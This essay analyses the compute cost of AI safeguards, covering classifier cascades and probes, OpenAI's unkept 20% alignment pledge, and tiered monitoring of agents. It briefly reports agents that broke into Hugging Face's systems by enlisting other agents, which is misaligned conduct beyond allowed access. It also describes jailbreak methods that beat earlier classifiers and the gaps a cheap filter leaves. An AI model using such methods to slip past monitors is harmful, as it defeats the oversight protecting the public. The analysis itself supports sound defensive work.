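By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, so American companies could all delay by two months and stay ahead. A single American company that delayed alone could not count on staying ahead, because the two leading companies were nearly tied. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164.

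In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic expects that it would divide its compute differently if developers agreed to slow down together. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and let outside auditors verify the figures. In their invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities, 4% for other research and 4% for safeguard classifiers. Real figures like these would give outsiders the share and the budget that the projection rule needs.

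### Safeguards that run all the time

The compute for a safeguard that processes every conversation grows with use, and so does the total compute for serving the model, so the safeguard's share stays level unless the safeguard needs less compute per conversation.

Anthropic has greatly reduced the compute cost of one such safeguard, its constitutional classifiers. These are separate models that monitor conversations for attempts to get help with, for example, chemical or biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 version added 23.7% to compute costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The 2026 version adds about 1% and refuses 0.05%.

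The 2025 version of the system checked prompts and replies separately, so attackers could hide a request by scattering it through a piece of code, or ask the model to use innocent words for dangerous chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first replaced the two checks with one classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt. In tests by human attackers, the rate of serious vulnerabilities roughly halved, but the new classifier used 50% more compute, which would put the overhead at about 36%.

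Next they split the work in two. A small classifier, about a third of the price of the large one, reads everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to the large one. The cost per conversation is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43

of what it would be if the large classifier read everything. With newer models and a faster pipeline, the total cost fell 5.4-fold, to an overhead of roughly 7%.

The last step used a probe, a very simple calculation on internal states the main model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra compute, so it took over reading every conversation, and a second probe helped the large classifier judge the flagged ones. This cut the added compute another eightfold, to just under 1%. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, people found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, about a quarter of the rate for a system like the 2025 version.

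If these overheads applied to everything Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, the 2025 version would cost about $560 million and the 2026 version about $24 million. Where compute is scarce, the 2025 version would also use 19% of serving capacity, and the 2026 version 1%.

These savings may not repeat. The 1% is a share of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, and the same classifier would add a higher percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. The classifiers also look for a narrow set of dangers, and covering each new one could raise the cost. IT之家 reports that Kaplan argues developers should make their monitors more capable in proportion to the models they watch. Such a monitor would cost a steady or rising share, since its price would follow that of the newest models without benefiting from the 13-fold yearly fall.

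### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A company can also fix the share of compute for alignment in advance. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on aligning systems much smarter than people. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised 20%.

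Even if kept in full, OpenAI's promise would have covered a quickly shrinking share of its compute, because it was for 20% of the compute the company held in 2023. If OpenAI's compute tripled each year, as its spending does now, that amount would be 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. A pledge of 20% of each year's compute would have required 27 times as much compute by the third year.

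Anthropic has made no such pledge, but it has published its 6% figure for safety compute. The figure is conservative, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, because Anthropic counts as capability work any compute that helps safety and capability equally. It is also a poor measure of effort because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, as Anthropic itself noted, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Repeating the same measurement every year would help with projections. If the share stays at 6% while the budget quadruples, safety compute also quadruples, which is enough to keep pace with everything in the first table except expert checking.

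### Spending most on the riskiest tasks

The competitive argument against expensive safety assumes that a company pays the tax on every task. If it pays only on the dangerous ones, the average can stay low. When a fraction f of tasks costs m times as much as usual, the overhead is

f × (m − 1)

Spending 100 times as much on one task in 1,000 adds 9.9% to the total cost. The extra money could pay for a more carefully vetted model, several independent monitors or a human review. Spending that much on one task in 100 adds 99%, so the company has to limit it to a very small share of tasks.

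Anthropic's two-stage classifier already works this way, and so does its monitoring of its own agents. 凤凰网 reports that an automatic monitor screens agents' actions before they happen and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people read only the 50 or so with the highest priority. If reading a transcript takes an hour and costs $150, reading 50 costs $7,500 a week, while reading all 100,000 would cost $15 million.

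Concentrating checks on the tasks that matter also slows the growth of expert checking. If only one in 100 of the original checks mattered, the bill would fall 100-fold, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would take about five years to cancel the saving. The developer would still have to find experts able to judge those few tasks.

The system's safety then depends on the cheap filter that sorts the tasks. Suppose the system makes a billion decisions a month, one in a million is dangerous, and the filter catches 90% of those 1,000. The other 100 get the ordinary treatment, however much the company spends on the 900 that the filter catches. Filters are also likely to miss dangers that nobody has listed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had asked other agents for help and written to shared infrastructure, actions that an earlier filter might well have treated as routine.

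Companies can rely less on the filter by arranging the work so that dangerous actions need special access. Most firms already handle payments this way, letting a few trusted employees pay from the bank account while everyone else sends them requests. An AI developer could likewise let only its most expensive and heavily vetted agents change the monitoring system or the code that trains the next model. Ordinary agents would have to ask them, and the company would pay the higher price only for those requests.
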